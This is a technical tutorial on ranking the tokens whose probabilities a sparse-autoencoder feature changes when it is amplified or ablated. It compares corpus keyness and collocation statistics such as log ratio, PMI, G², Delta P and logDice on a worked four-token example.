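A base-2 log ratio of 1 means that the probability doubled. " gauge" ranks first by log ratio, by a wide margin, because it became eight times as likely in one context. " chart" ranks first by change in average probability, whether the change is measured as a difference (0.100 against 0.0035) or a ratio (2.0 against 1.14).

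Both rankings are valid. Averaging logarithms gives every context the same weight, even where the token is extremely unlikely, so a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million counts as much as a rise from 0.5% to 50%. Averaging probabilities gives most weight to contexts where the token was already plausible. An average probability also corresponds to a word's share of a corpus, so anyone who wants to use keyness statistics should save the probabilities as well as the logits.

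Rankings by logit increase and by probability increase are easy to confuse. Paulo and colleagues give an explainer model lists of tokens and ask it to describe the feature. In their instructions, they call these the tokens "whose logits increased the most" but list them in order of probability increase.

Counting words in generated text could easily miss the change in " gauge". With 1,000 sampled tokens for each condition, it would appear about 25 times without the feature and 29 times with it. The difference of 3.5 has a standard error of about 7, so " gauge" might even appear less often in the sample with the feature.

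### Match the strength

Ablation has no strength to choose, because the text determines how active the feature is. For amplification, the choice matters a great deal. Leaving normalization and later layers aside, adding $\alpha$ to a feature's activation changes each logit by $\alpha r_v$. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes exponentially:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{q_A}{q_B}\, e^{\alpha (r_A - r_B)}$$

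If A's score is 0.2 above B's, adding 5 to the activation multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 2.7, and adding 20 multiplies it by 55. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for whole concepts, assuming that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions.

Exponential growth can't continue for long, because probabilities have to sum to one. Take the earlier toy vocabulary, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a feature that gives the three tokens scores of 0, 1 and 1.5:

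| Strength $\alpha$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 6 | under 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 4.4 |

At a strength of 0.5, token 2 gains the most probability. At a strength of 6, its probability is half its starting value, even though the feature still raises its logit. The ranking of tokens by logit change is the same at every strength.

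Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most tokens rise and then fall this way in a simplified model, and saw the same pattern in eleven real models. They steered with differences between average activations rather than with SAE features, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on where the direction comes from. They also proved that as the strength of a vector $d$ added at every position increases, the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d)$ whatever the prompt. For an SAE feature, this limit is the normalized logit readout. Extreme amplification therefore takes many model runs to produce a list that one matrix multiplication would give.

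Features also differ in how much a given strength does. Paulo and colleagues deal with this by defining strength as the average KL divergence between the reference and target predictions:

$$D = \text{average over contexts of } \sum_v q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

They adjust $\alpha$ for each feature until $D$ reaches a chosen value. Otherwise, a feature could look easy to interpret just because they turned it up so far that the model wrote the same few words after every prompt.

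For small direct effects, $D$ is roughly $\alpha^2/2$ times the variance of the scores $r_v$ under the reference probabilities, so doubling the strength quadruples it. Measured curves are less regular:

- *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports a flat stretch followed by a roughly linear rise, for changes along the directions of SAE reconstruction errors.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also reports nearly linear growth over a limited range, with slopes that differ fivefold between cases, although each line rests on only three strengths.

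Paulo and colleagues use a binary search to find the right strength $\alpha$, because no formula gives it in advance. They stop when the divergence is within 10% of the target, but sometimes they can't get that close because the divergence doesn't always grow steadily with strength.

The target should be fairly low. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses targets of 0.25 and 0.5 to generate text. At a target of 1, a feature about buying things made Gemma-2 2B repeat "purchase" over and over. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that beyond some strength, general damage to the output outweighs the intended effect, and that this limit differs between methods and models.

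Matching features at equal divergence can make a feature with little influence look as powerful as any other, because it may need many times its natural activation to reach a divergence of 0.25. It therefore helps to report the strength on a natural scale as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives strengths in units of the typical size of the activations at that layer. The researchers then pick the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%. That is a good rule for finding out what a feature can make a model do, but it doesn't make different features comparable.

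### TokenChange, step by step

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned amplification into a simple procedure called TokenChange:

1. Take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model and record the logit of every token in the vocabulary at each of the 1,024 positions.
3. Clamp the feature to a fixed value and run the same prompts again.
4. Subtract the first set of logits from the second and average over all positions, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary.
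5. Give the 20 highest and 20 lowest tokens to an explainer model, which writes a description of the feature.

Clamping is less of a problem in random text than in text about the feature's topic. The dashboard feature is active at 0.003% of positions, which would give an average of 0.03 active positions among the 1,024, so clamping it is practically the same as adding a fixed amount. But with random text, the procedure may never test the feature in the kind of context where the model uses it. Averaging logits makes this worse, since tokens that fit none of the prompts can still reach the top.

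Any new implementation should keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the second run, because the first run uses the unmodified model. If the clamp acts at every position, attention can carry the feature's effects forward from earlier positions, so the average measures more than one activation's effect on the next token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't distinguish promoted from suppressed tokens when they describe a feature, although the procedure provides that information.

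They noticed that TokenChange often led to much the same description as the logit readout, and it scored about as well in most of their tests. The extra runs are more likely to be useful for features whose effects pass through many later layers.

### What it costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each method needs to describe every neuron in the feedforward layers of Gemma-2 2B. Their estimates are $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ for TokenChange, $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for the logit readout, and $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ for the usual method, which searches 3.2 million tokens of text for passages that activate each neuron.

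The operation count given for TokenChange looks far too low. The search takes about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, and at that rate the TokenChange count covers only about 8,000 tokens, or eight runs of 1,024. The model has about 240,000 of these neurons, and each needs its own clamped run. All those runs would take roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, nearly 80 times as many as the search. The search covers every neuron in a single pass through the text, so TokenChange takes less compute only up to about 3,000 features, though it takes very little for one feature or a few hundred.

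Before ablating a feature, the researcher must also search for contexts where it is active. Each context then needs only two partial runs, because everything before the SAE's layer is the same in both.

Storage can be a bigger problem than computation, because Gemma 2 produces 256,000 logits per position. Hoang and colleagues save only the change in the final normalized vector, which has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, and multiply by $W_U$ when they need logits. To get an average logit change, one can average these vectors and multiply once. This doesn't work for average probabilities, which need a softmax in every context.

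### When the next token is not enough

Some effects appear only after several tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a layer-23 feature of Gemma-2 2B whose logit readout is about games and players. After the prompt "We", the model first wrote "are a group of friends" and only later "a fun night of bowling". The word "are" would be a likely continuation with or without the feature, so comparing next-token predictions there could easily miss the theme.

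In such cases researchers have the model generate text. Paulo and colleagues generate up to 8 new tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues up to 25, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* uses 50. The feature's effect has more chances to appear in longer texts, but generating them reintroduces the sampling error that exact probabilities avoid. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's words can become more likely and still be too improbable to appear in the samples.

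Generated texts also diverge between runs. Once the amplified run has written "bowling", words like "alley" become likely simply because they often follow "bowling", and a word count would include them in the feature's effect. One way to limit this is to fix a continuation in advance, feed the same words to the model in both runs, and compare the probabilities at every position. This comparison also uses exact probabilities. The continuation has to give the feature an opportunity to act, so it makes sense to take some continuations from the amplified model's output and some from ordinary text.

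## Score each token with keyness and collocation statistics

After the two runs, every token has a target probability $p_v$ and a reference probability $q_v$. A keyness or collocation statistic turns each pair into one score, and sorting the scores gives the list. Suppose a feature for cold things acts in one context, raises the logits of four tokens by the amounts below, and leaves every other logit alone:

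| Token | Reference $q$ | Logit change | Target $p$ | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0658 | 1.3 |
| " ice" | 0.001 | 2 | 0.00721 | 7.2 |
| " icicle" | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.00119 | 11.9 |
| "zzle" | 0.0000001 | 4 | 0.0000053 | 53 |

These numbers are invented. The sum of exponentials in the softmax grows by 2.5%, so each target probability is $q_v e^{\Delta\ell_v}/1.025$, and every token outside the table becomes 2.4% less likely. Each of the four tokens ranks first under at least one reasonable statistic, though most people would probably say that the feature promotes " ice".

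### Count co-occurrences or switch the feature

Most of these statistics start from a table of four counts. For one feature and one token $t$, the table is:

| | Next token is $t$ | Next token is another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ |
| Feature inactive | $c$ | $d$ | $c+d$ |

The four cells add up to $n$. If the feature and the token were independent, the top left cell would hold about $E = (a+b)(a+c)/n$.

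One way to fill the table that takes little compute is to run the model over a lot of text and record, at each position, whether the feature is active and which token comes next. This is ordinary collocation with the feature as the node, and it doesn't measure a causal effect. If somebody wrote the text before the model ran, the feature can't have influenced the next word. Suppose 1,000 of a million positions are in text about freezers, and " ice" comes next at 5% of those positions and 0.01% of the others, whether or not the feature is active. If the feature is active at 900 freezer positions and 100 others, " ice" follows 4.5% of the active positions and 0.0105% of the inactive ones. It is then about 430 times as frequent when the feature is active, even if removing the feature wouldn't change the model's prediction.

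In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), researchers at Anthropic raised a related worry that, because an SAE learns from activations alone, its features could reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's predictions. They tested this by ablating features. Removing a feature for Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the only tokens the feature had been making less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

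Switching the feature fills the same table in a different way. The top row holds $N$ predictions with the feature acting, and the bottom row holds $N$ predictions for the same contexts without it. The expected counts are

$$a = Np_v \qquad b = N(1-p_v) \qquad c = Nq_v \qquad d = N(1-q_v)$$

The counts only serve to put exact probabilities into formulas made for counts, so there is no need to sample the $N$ tokens. All the scores below use this version of the table.

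### Log ratio

CASS's *Log Ratio*, an informal introduction by the linguist Andrew Hardie, proposes a simple measure of how much more frequent a word is in one corpus than in another. In terms of predictions it is

$$\text{log ratio} = \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

As before, each point means a doubling. Hardie wanted to replace the log-likelihood score, which ranks words by how strong the evidence for a difference is, so a small difference can rank at the top.

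For a single context, interpretability researchers already have this number. It is the logit change minus the shared softmax constant, which is 0.025 in the example, converted to base 2:

$$\log_2\frac{p_v}{q_v} = \frac{\Delta\ell_v - 0.025}{\ln 2}$$

which gives 0.40 for " the", 2.85 for " ice", 3.57 for " icicle" and 5.74 for "zzle". **In one context, a ranking by logit change is a ranking by log ratio.** The same holds for the logit readout, as far as the direct effect is all there is and normalization changes nothing but the scale.

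Linguists know well that effect-size measures such as the log ratio favour very rare words. In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert separates these from measures based on hypothesis tests, which favour frequent words, and from rules of thumb with no statistical theory behind them. In the example, the log ratio ranks "zzle" first because the formula ignores how likely a token was to begin with. Even with the feature acting, "zzle" would turn up only about once in 190,000 draws.

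Sampling error is part of the usual problem with rare words, but the exact probabilities used here have no sampling error. Evert corrects for it with a conservative log ratio, which uses the end of a confidence interval nearest to zero. Exact probabilities have no such interval, so the correction would not change the score for "zzle", which the feature makes 53 times as likely in this context. A confidence interval also would not help us judge whether that increase is important.

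With several contexts, one can average the log ratios, as TokenChange in effect does, or average the probabilities before taking the ratio. The two methods can rank tokens differently, as they did with " chart" and " gauge".

Oh and Schuler (2023) used this measure with ablation in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. They removed the contribution of one input word at a time from a model's final logits and recorded the base-2 log ratio of the next word's probabilities with and without it. They compared the importance of different input words for one next word, whereas a feature's token list compares many possible next words for one feature. In a small OPT model (about 125 million parameters), the scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes, two other common measures of importance.

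Hardie points out that a log ratio near zero identifies a "lockword", a word that is about equally frequent in both corpora. A low log-likelihood score can't do that, because it may only mean that the word is rare. For a feature, log ratios near zero show which tokens' probabilities it barely changes.

(For very unlikely tokens, it is safer to compute the log ratio from logits than from stored probabilities. In the standard 16-bit format, the nearest number to 0.0000001 is about 0.00000012.)

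### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* traces the measure to Fano in 1961, and Sketch Engine, a widely used corpus tool, credits its use for word association to Church and Hanks in 1990. In terms of the table,

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{active}, t)}{P(\text{active})\,P(t)} = \log_2\frac{a}{E}$$

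When the two rows have equal totals, PMI becomes $\log_2(p_v/m_v)$, where $m_v = (p_v+q_v)/2$ is the token's average probability over the two runs. PMI compares the active row with both rows together, while the log ratio compares it with the inactive row. The two measures rank the tokens in the same order because $p_v/m_v$ rises whenever $p_v/q_v$ rises.

The PMI scores are close together, though, at 0.18, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.97. Half of all the predictions are in the active row, so PMI can't exceed 1, the score of a token that appears only when the feature is active. In ordinary collocation, the node word is rare, so the maximum is very high and PMI nearly equals the log ratio.

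Normalized PMI, which Bouma introduced in 2009, rescales the score to run from −1 for events that never occur together to 1 for events that always do:

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\text{PMI}}{-\log_2 P(\text{active}, t)}$$

The denominator is large for rare combinations, which lowers the scores of rare tokens. In the example, " ice" scores highest at 0.100, followed by " icicle" at 0.082, "zzle" at 0.053 and " the" at 0.038.

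This ranking depends on having made the two rows the same size. Suppose the feature acted in 0.003% of the predictions, as the dashboard feature does in ordinary text, and each token kept the same $p$ and $q$. The scores would then be 0.18 for "zzle", 0.14 for " icicle", 0.13 for " ice" and 0.02 for " the", so "zzle" would rank first again even though the feature's effect on each token hadn't changed. In a switching experiment the researcher chooses the share of active predictions, so a ranking that depends on it isn't a good description of the feature.

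### The log-likelihood score

The log-likelihood score, written $G^2$, measures how strong the evidence is that a token's rate differs between the rows. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, introduced it to the analysis of text. It adds up, over all four cells, the observed count $O$ times the logarithm of its ratio to the expected count:

$$G^2 = 2\sum_{\text{cells}} O \ln\frac{O}{E_{\text{cell}}}$$

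For "college" in the Clinton and Trump corpora, the log ratio is 3.95 and $G^2$ is about 214, even counting only the two cells for "college". If both corpora were ten times as large with the same rates, the log ratio would still be 3.95, but $G^2$ would be about 2,140.

Dunning wanted a test that worked on rare words, because most words are rare and the tests in use at the time broke down on them. In 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank, ranking pairs of adjacent words by Pearson's chi-squared statistic put pairs that occurred once, such as "write offs" and "wood pulp", at the top. Only 11 of the 2,693 pairs were frequent enough for that test to be valid. Ranking by $G^2$ put "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" at the top. Dunning used the score to bring out strongly associated pairs, and said it was not a real test of independence because words in a text are never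 independent.

For switched predictions, the original reason to prefer $G^2$ mostly disappears, because no token occurs just once by chance. Chi-squared scores for the four tokens are about 23, 47, 9 and 0.05, which rank the tokens in the same order as $G^2$. There is another reason to prefer $G^2$, which takes a short derivation to show.

Some keyword software leaves out the two cells for all other words. The expected count of token $v$ is then $Nm_v$ in each row, and filling in $Np_v$ and $Nq_v$ for the observed counts gives

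$$G^2_v = 2N\Big[\,q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v} + p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v}\Big]$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, " the" scores 21.7, " ice" 53.0, " icicle" 10.8 and "zzle" 0.07. (Adding the other two cells would raise " the" to 23.1 and hardly change the rest. These are also the scores at the expected counts, and real samples would scatter around them.)

Now add the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The sum of $p_v \ln(p_v/m_v)$ is the KL divergence from the average distribution $m$ to $p$, and the other sum is the same thing for $q$. The average of these two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions. Therefore

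$$\sum_v G^2_v = 2N\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)\big] = 4N \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p, q)$$

**Each token's two-cell $G^2$ is its share of the total change in the prediction.** None of the shares can be negative. The KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ also splits into one term per token, but some of those terms are negative, so they are awkward as shares. In the example, the scores add up to about 88.5. " ice" accounts for 60% of the change, " the" for 25%, " icicle" for 12% and "zzle" for less than 0.1%. The remaining 3% is spread over all the tokens that became slightly less likely.

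Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to run the model with or without the feature, then shows you one token drawn from the prediction. The JSD is the average amount of information that token gives you about how the coin landed. Here it is only about 0.003 bits, most of which comes from the token " ice".

To see why " ice" wins, write $r = p_v/q_v$ and take out the expected count without the feature:

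$$G^2_v = Nq_v \times 2\Big[\,r\ln\frac{2r}{1+r} + \ln\frac{2}{1+r}\Big]$$

The second factor depends only on the ratio. For " the" the product is 500 × 0.0435, and for " ice" it is 10 × 5.3. The factor is higher for " icicle" (10.8) and highest for "zzle" (65), but their expected counts are only 1 and 0.001.

Gries argues that $G^2$ mixes frequency with association in a way that is hard to interpret, and he prefers to measure the two separately. His association score starts from a KL divergence between a word's distribution over the two corpora and the corpora's relative sizes. In natural logarithms, two-cell $G^2$ equals that divergence times twice the word's total count. His objection is fair if the goal is to measure association alone, but dividing by the count here ranks the tokens in the same order as the log ratio, with "zzle" first. To identify the tokens that account for most of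 the change in a prediction, the score should also take frequency into account.

Three practical points follow from the formula:

- With exact probabilities, $N$ multiplies every score equally and cannot change the order. It can change which tokens pass a significance threshold. The usual threshold is 3.84, and " icicle" passes it at $N = 10{,}000$ but scores only 1.1 at $N = 1{,}000$. Since $N$ is imaginary, the threshold means nothing here, and whether the effect holds in other contexts depends on how many contexts one has tried.
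- $G^2$ is positive for tokens that lose probability as well, so a list of promoted tokens needs the sign of $p_v - q_v$ attached.
- With several contexts, averaging the probabilities first can hide an effect. If the feature raises " ice" in one context and lowers it equally in another, the averages match and the score is zero. Computing each token's share within every context and then averaging the shares avoids this.

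### Smoothed ratio and Delta P

The lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff had little patience with significance tests for words. Kilgarriff, in *Simple maths for keywords*, argues that they serve only to reject the hypothesis that language is random, which everyone knows to be false. The same could be said of a feature, since removing almost any feature changes every probability a little. His alternative is to add a constant to both frequencies before dividing:

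$$\text{smoothed ratio} = \frac{p_v + k}{q_v + k}$$

The ratio still measures how many times as likely a token became, but a change much smaller than $k$ leaves the ratio close to 1. Kilgarriff gives the example of a rare word that occurs 10 times per million words in one corpus and never in the other. Adding 1 to both frequencies gives a ratio of 11, and adding 100 gives 1.1.

Kilgarriff's default of 100 per million corresponds to $k = 0.0001$. The order of the four tokens depends a great deal on this choice:

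| $k$ | " the" | " ice" | " icicle" | "zzle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1.32 | 7.21 | 11.9 | **27.1** |
| 0.00001 | 1.32 | 7.15 | **10.9** | 1.52 |
| 0.0001 | 1.32 | **6.64** | 6.44 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | **1.11** | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

At the default setting, " ice" scores only slightly higher than " icicle". "zzle" scores almost zero because both its probabilities are far below 0.0001, and " the" scores low because its ratio was already low.

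Depending on the constant $k$, the same formula can put any of the four tokens first, which Kilgarriff considers an advantage. He compared student essays in the arts and humanities with essays in the social sciences. With a constant of 10 per million, the top words were "poem", "god" and "historian", and with 1,000 they were "his", "he" and "man". Both lists are true of the essays, and the user decides which range of frequencies to look at. The formula makes this choice explicit. Ranking by logit change amounts to setting $k = 0$, though few people who publish such a ranking would think of it as a choice.

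As $k$ becomes very large, the smoothed ratio approaches $1 + (p_v - q_v)/k$, which ranks tokens by the plain difference in probability. This difference is Delta P, a measure from psychology of how well a cue predicts an outcome:

$$\Delta P = P(t \mid \text{active}) - P(t \mid \text{inactive}) = p_v - q_v$$

The difference in a token's probability measures how many more times per prediction the token would appear with the feature than without it. Per 10,000 predictions, the feature adds about 158 cases of " the", 62 of " ice", 11 of " icicle" and 0.05 of "zzle". The token " the" ranks first because a 32% rise in a common token adds more occurrences than a sevenfold rise in an uncommon one.

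Political scientists call this measure the difference of proportions. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) used it in *Fightin' Words* to compare Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. The top word on the Democratic list was "to", and "the" dominated the Republican list. The lists also included some informative words, since Republicans talked more about babies and Democrats more about women. Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting function words, because that would also remove "her", which matters in a debate on abortion.

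Their main explanation is that common words show large differences through sampling variation alone. This doesn't apply to exact probabilities, where the rise in " the" is real, but the rise may still be uninteresting. A feature that makes a noun likely will often make " the" likely too, because " the" often comes before the noun, and a reader learns little from it about the feature's topic.

Interpretability researchers already use Delta P under another name. Paulo and colleagues list tokens for their explainer model in order of probability increase, which is the same as ranking them by Delta P.

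Delta P can also be calculated in the other direction, predicting the feature from the token, as $P(\text{active} \mid t) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{not } t)$. The four scores are then 0.07, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.48, and "zzle" ranks first. When "zzle" appears, the feature was almost certainly active, but "zzle" appears very rarely. Reports of Delta P should therefore state the direction.

### T-score and log-odds with a prior

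Two more measures reduce the scores of words with unreliable counts. Bestgen (2021), in *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams*, cites Church and colleagues (1991) for the t-score, which divides the surplus in the top left cell by a rough standard error:

$$t = \frac{a - E}{\sqrt{a}} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(p_v - q_v)}{2\sqrt{p_v}}$$

The second form holds for equal rows. In this form, the t-score is Delta P with a moderate penalty for common tokens, which is enough to rank " ice" (3.66) above " the" (3.09).

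Monroe and colleagues recommend methods that pull unreliable estimates towards a prior. The best known of these starts from odds, the probability of a token divided by the probability of everything else. It then adds imaginary counts to both corpora, usually in proportion to word frequencies in a large background corpus. These counts form a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of stating what one expects a set of proportions to be before seeing the data. If $y$ is a word's count, $\alpha_v$ its imaginary count and $\alpha_0$ the total of all imaginary counts, the smoothed log-odds in a corpus of $N$ words is

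$$\lambda = \ln\frac{y + \alpha_v}{N + \alpha_0 - y - \alpha_v}$$

The score is the difference between the two corpora, divided by its approximate standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\lambda_{\text{target}} - \lambda_{\text{reference}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_{\text{target}} + \alpha_v} + \dfrac{1}{y_{\text{reference}} + \alpha_v}}}$$

(The online guide *Weighted log odds ratio* leaves out the square root in its final formula. That would change the ranking, so the formula isn't safe to copy.)

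In the example, with $N = 10{,}000$ and 1,000 imaginary tokens distributed like the reference predictions, " ice" scores 5.9, " the" 4.7, " icicle" 2.4 and "zzle" 0.1. The log-odds difference of "zzle" is still the largest of the four, at 3.9, but its standard deviation is about 30.

That standard deviation, like the t-score's denominator, describes uncertainty that a researcher with exact probabilities doesn't have. Both formulas still usefully give less weight to tokens that would rarely appear, but the weighting no longer has its statistical justification. Bestgen shows how much that justification helps with real counts. He shuffled a corpus of conversations twenty million times to find which word pairs could be as frequent as they are by chance, then checked how well each measure ranked the other pairs above these. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a simple version of the log-likelihood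 score reached 0.993, the t-score 0.931, PMI 0.756 and raw frequency 0.588.

Odds are useful for very likely tokens. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, so its log ratio cannot exceed 1. If the feature raises it to 0.99, the odds go from 1 to 99. A log ratio would rank this increase below the rise in " ice", even though the token is now almost certain to come next.

### logDice

Lexicographers often use logDice, which Rychlý (2008), in *A Lexicographer-Friendly Association Score*, defined as

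$$\text{logDice} = 14 + \log_2\frac{2a}{(a+b)+(a+c)}$$

logDice measures what share of two items' occurrences are occurrences together. Its maximum is 14, for two items that never appear apart, and each point lower means half as much overlap. Rychlý compared several measures on words found near "break" in the British National Corpus. The t-score ranked "the", a full stop and a comma highest, while PMI ranked "spell-wall", "deadlock" and "hoodoo" highest. The Dice coefficient, which is logDice without the logarithm and the 14, gave "down", "silence", "into" and "leg", which is clearly the best list for a dictionary entry on "break".

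It would be natural to expect the same success with a feature, but the measure fails badly here. With equal rows it becomes

$$14 + \log_2\frac{2p_v}{1 + p_v + q_v}$$

which mostly just ranks tokens by how likely they are with the feature acting. " the" gets 10.9, " ice" 7.9, " icicle" 5.3 and "zzle" −2.5. A comma that fell from 0.1 to 0.0976 would get 11.4 and beat all of them, even though the feature made it less likely.

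The formula contains no comparison with chance. In Rychlý's data, "the" scores low because most of its occurrences are nowhere near "break". In a switching experiment, half of all the predictions are in the active row, so being common lowers a token's score only slightly. If the feature acted in only 0.003% of predictions, " icicle" would rank first with the same probabilities, with a score of 3.2. As with normalized PMI, the ranking depends on how many predictions the researcher puts in each row.

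### The four tokens compared

| Measure | " the" | " ice" | " icicle" | "zzle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0.40 | 2.85 | 3.57 | **5.74** |
| PMI | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.88 | **0.97** |
| Normalized PMI | 0.038 | **0.100** | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| Two-cell $G^2$ | 21.7 | **53.0** | 10.8 | 0.07 |
| t-score | 3.09 | **3.66** | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| Log-odds with prior ($z$) | 4.7 | **5.9** | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Smoothed ratio, $k = 0.0001$ | 1.32 | **6.64** | 6.44 | 1.05 |
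| Delta P | **0.0158** | 0.0062 | 0.0011 | 0.000005 |
| logDice | **10.9** | 7.9 | 5.3 | −2.5 |

The numbers in this example were chosen to make " ice" the obvious right answer. If " ice" had a starting probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, " the" would rank first under $G^2$. The rankings may differ for real features, but the reasons for them still apply. The log ratio and PMI depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, Delta P depends only on their difference, and $G^2$ and the smoothed ratio combine the size of the ratio with the token's frequency.

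For measuring a feature's effect on predictions, the log ratio, the smoothed ratio, Delta P and a token's share of the JSD have the advantage of needing only $p$ and $q$ (and a stated $k$). The t-score and the log-odds score also use a standard error, even though nobody drew any samples, and normalized PMI and logDice also depend on the size of the rows.

### Related measures in SAE research

SAE researchers have used statistics of this kind, though mostly to describe texts. *Towards Monosemanticity* contains what its authors call a log-likelihood ratio. Despite the name, it isn't $G^2$. To check that a feature responded to Arabic script, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues scored pieces of input text by

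$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

where $s$ is a string of tokens. This has the form of PMI between the string and the script. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this score, after they set negative scores to zero. They also report that Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That is a ratio of about 620, or a PMI of 9.3 between the feature and the script. All these numbers concern the text that switches the feature on. For its effect on the output they used logit scores and ablation.

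In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use normalized PMI to find pairs of features that tend to occur in the same documents. They run texts through Llama 3.3 70B and record which of an SAE's 65,536 features are active anywhere in each text. Then they look for pairs with high normalized PMI and dissimilar labels, because features with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", are expected to occur together. In one test, they mixed ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 ordinary texts. The method recovered these combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them when the texts were shuffled into some orders but not others. In a collection of internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

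Normalized PMI suits that task better than it suits a switching experiment, because the documents determine how often each feature occurs. Jiang and colleagues compare two sets of documents by subtracting the share of documents with a given feature in one set from the share in the other, which is Delta P with documents in place of predictions. They checked the resulting hypotheses automatically and report that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in its answers more often than nine other models, by about 20 percentage points. Their SAE belongs to the model that reads the answers, so the comparison describes what Grok-4 wrote but doesn't identify which features inside Grok-4 made it write that way.

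## Correct for how common each token is

The ranking of the four tokens changed from one statistic to the next mainly because the statistics treat common and rare tokens differently. Linguists and interpretability researchers both call this frequency bias, but they use the name for at least three problems, and correcting one can make another worse.

### Rare tokens, common tokens and repeated wording

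Rare-token bias affects the log ratio and any statistic that ranks tokens in the same order, including the logit change. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 1,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.001 or more in a given context. Gemma 2 has 256,000 tokens, so at least 99.6% of them are below that level at any position. If a statistic doesn't account for probability, nearly all of its candidates come from this group, and a few of them will have large ratios by chance.

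Common-token bias affects Delta P and, to a lesser degree, $G^2$. Both have simple approximations when the changes are small. Let $x_v = \ln(p_v/q_v)$ be the log ratio in natural logarithms and $m_v$ the token's average probability over the two runs:

$$\Delta P \approx m_v x_v \qquad\qquad G^2_v \approx \frac{N}{2}\, m_v x_v^2$$

A token 100 times rarer than another needs 100 times the log ratio to match it on Delta P, but only 10 times to match it on $G^2$. In the four-token example, " ice" is about 14 times rarer than " the" and has about 7 times its log ratio, so it ranks above " the" under $G^2$ but below it under Delta P.

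Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe repeated-wording bias as a fault in explanations based on the passages that activate a feature most. These passages often share a phrase rather than a topic, and the bias has little to do with the probability of any single token. For one feature of Mistral-7B-Instruct, all five passages contained the words "Provide step".

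Wu, Yuan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of text, in which each word depends on a slowly drifting topic and on small local changes. A text of $N$ words therefore has one topic but $N$ local patterns, and the local patterns dominate both the SAE's training and the search for passages. This explanation is plausible but not rigorous. The topic influences every one of the $N$ words in their formula, so it's not obvious that it should count only once.

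*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives more direct evidence that repetition affects SAEs. It reports that in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short token sequences occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence. SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct the activations of frequent tokens more accurately, and the SAEs in later layers also tend to memorize common pairs of tokens.

Repetition isn't always a bias, however. If a feature is active only on the word "CSV", then a list that contains "CSV" five times accurately shows what activates it. The list is misleading when someone uses it to describe the feature's effect on the output, which the passages don't measure. Switching experiments do measure that effect, but their contexts can also be repetitive if the researcher takes them from the top of the activation list, and five contexts that end in "Provide step" are not much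 better than one.

### Traces of frequency in the unembedding matrix

The logit readout uses no contexts, but it can still depend on how common a token was in the training text, because training shapes the token's row of the unembedding matrix.

If decoder directions were random, the spread of a token's scores over all features would be proportional to the length of its unembedding row. Suppose one token's row is twice as long as the others. A score that is four standard deviations from the mean for an ordinary token is only two for this one, so chance produces it about 700 times as often. The token would appear at the top of many unrelated lists and at the bottom of many others.

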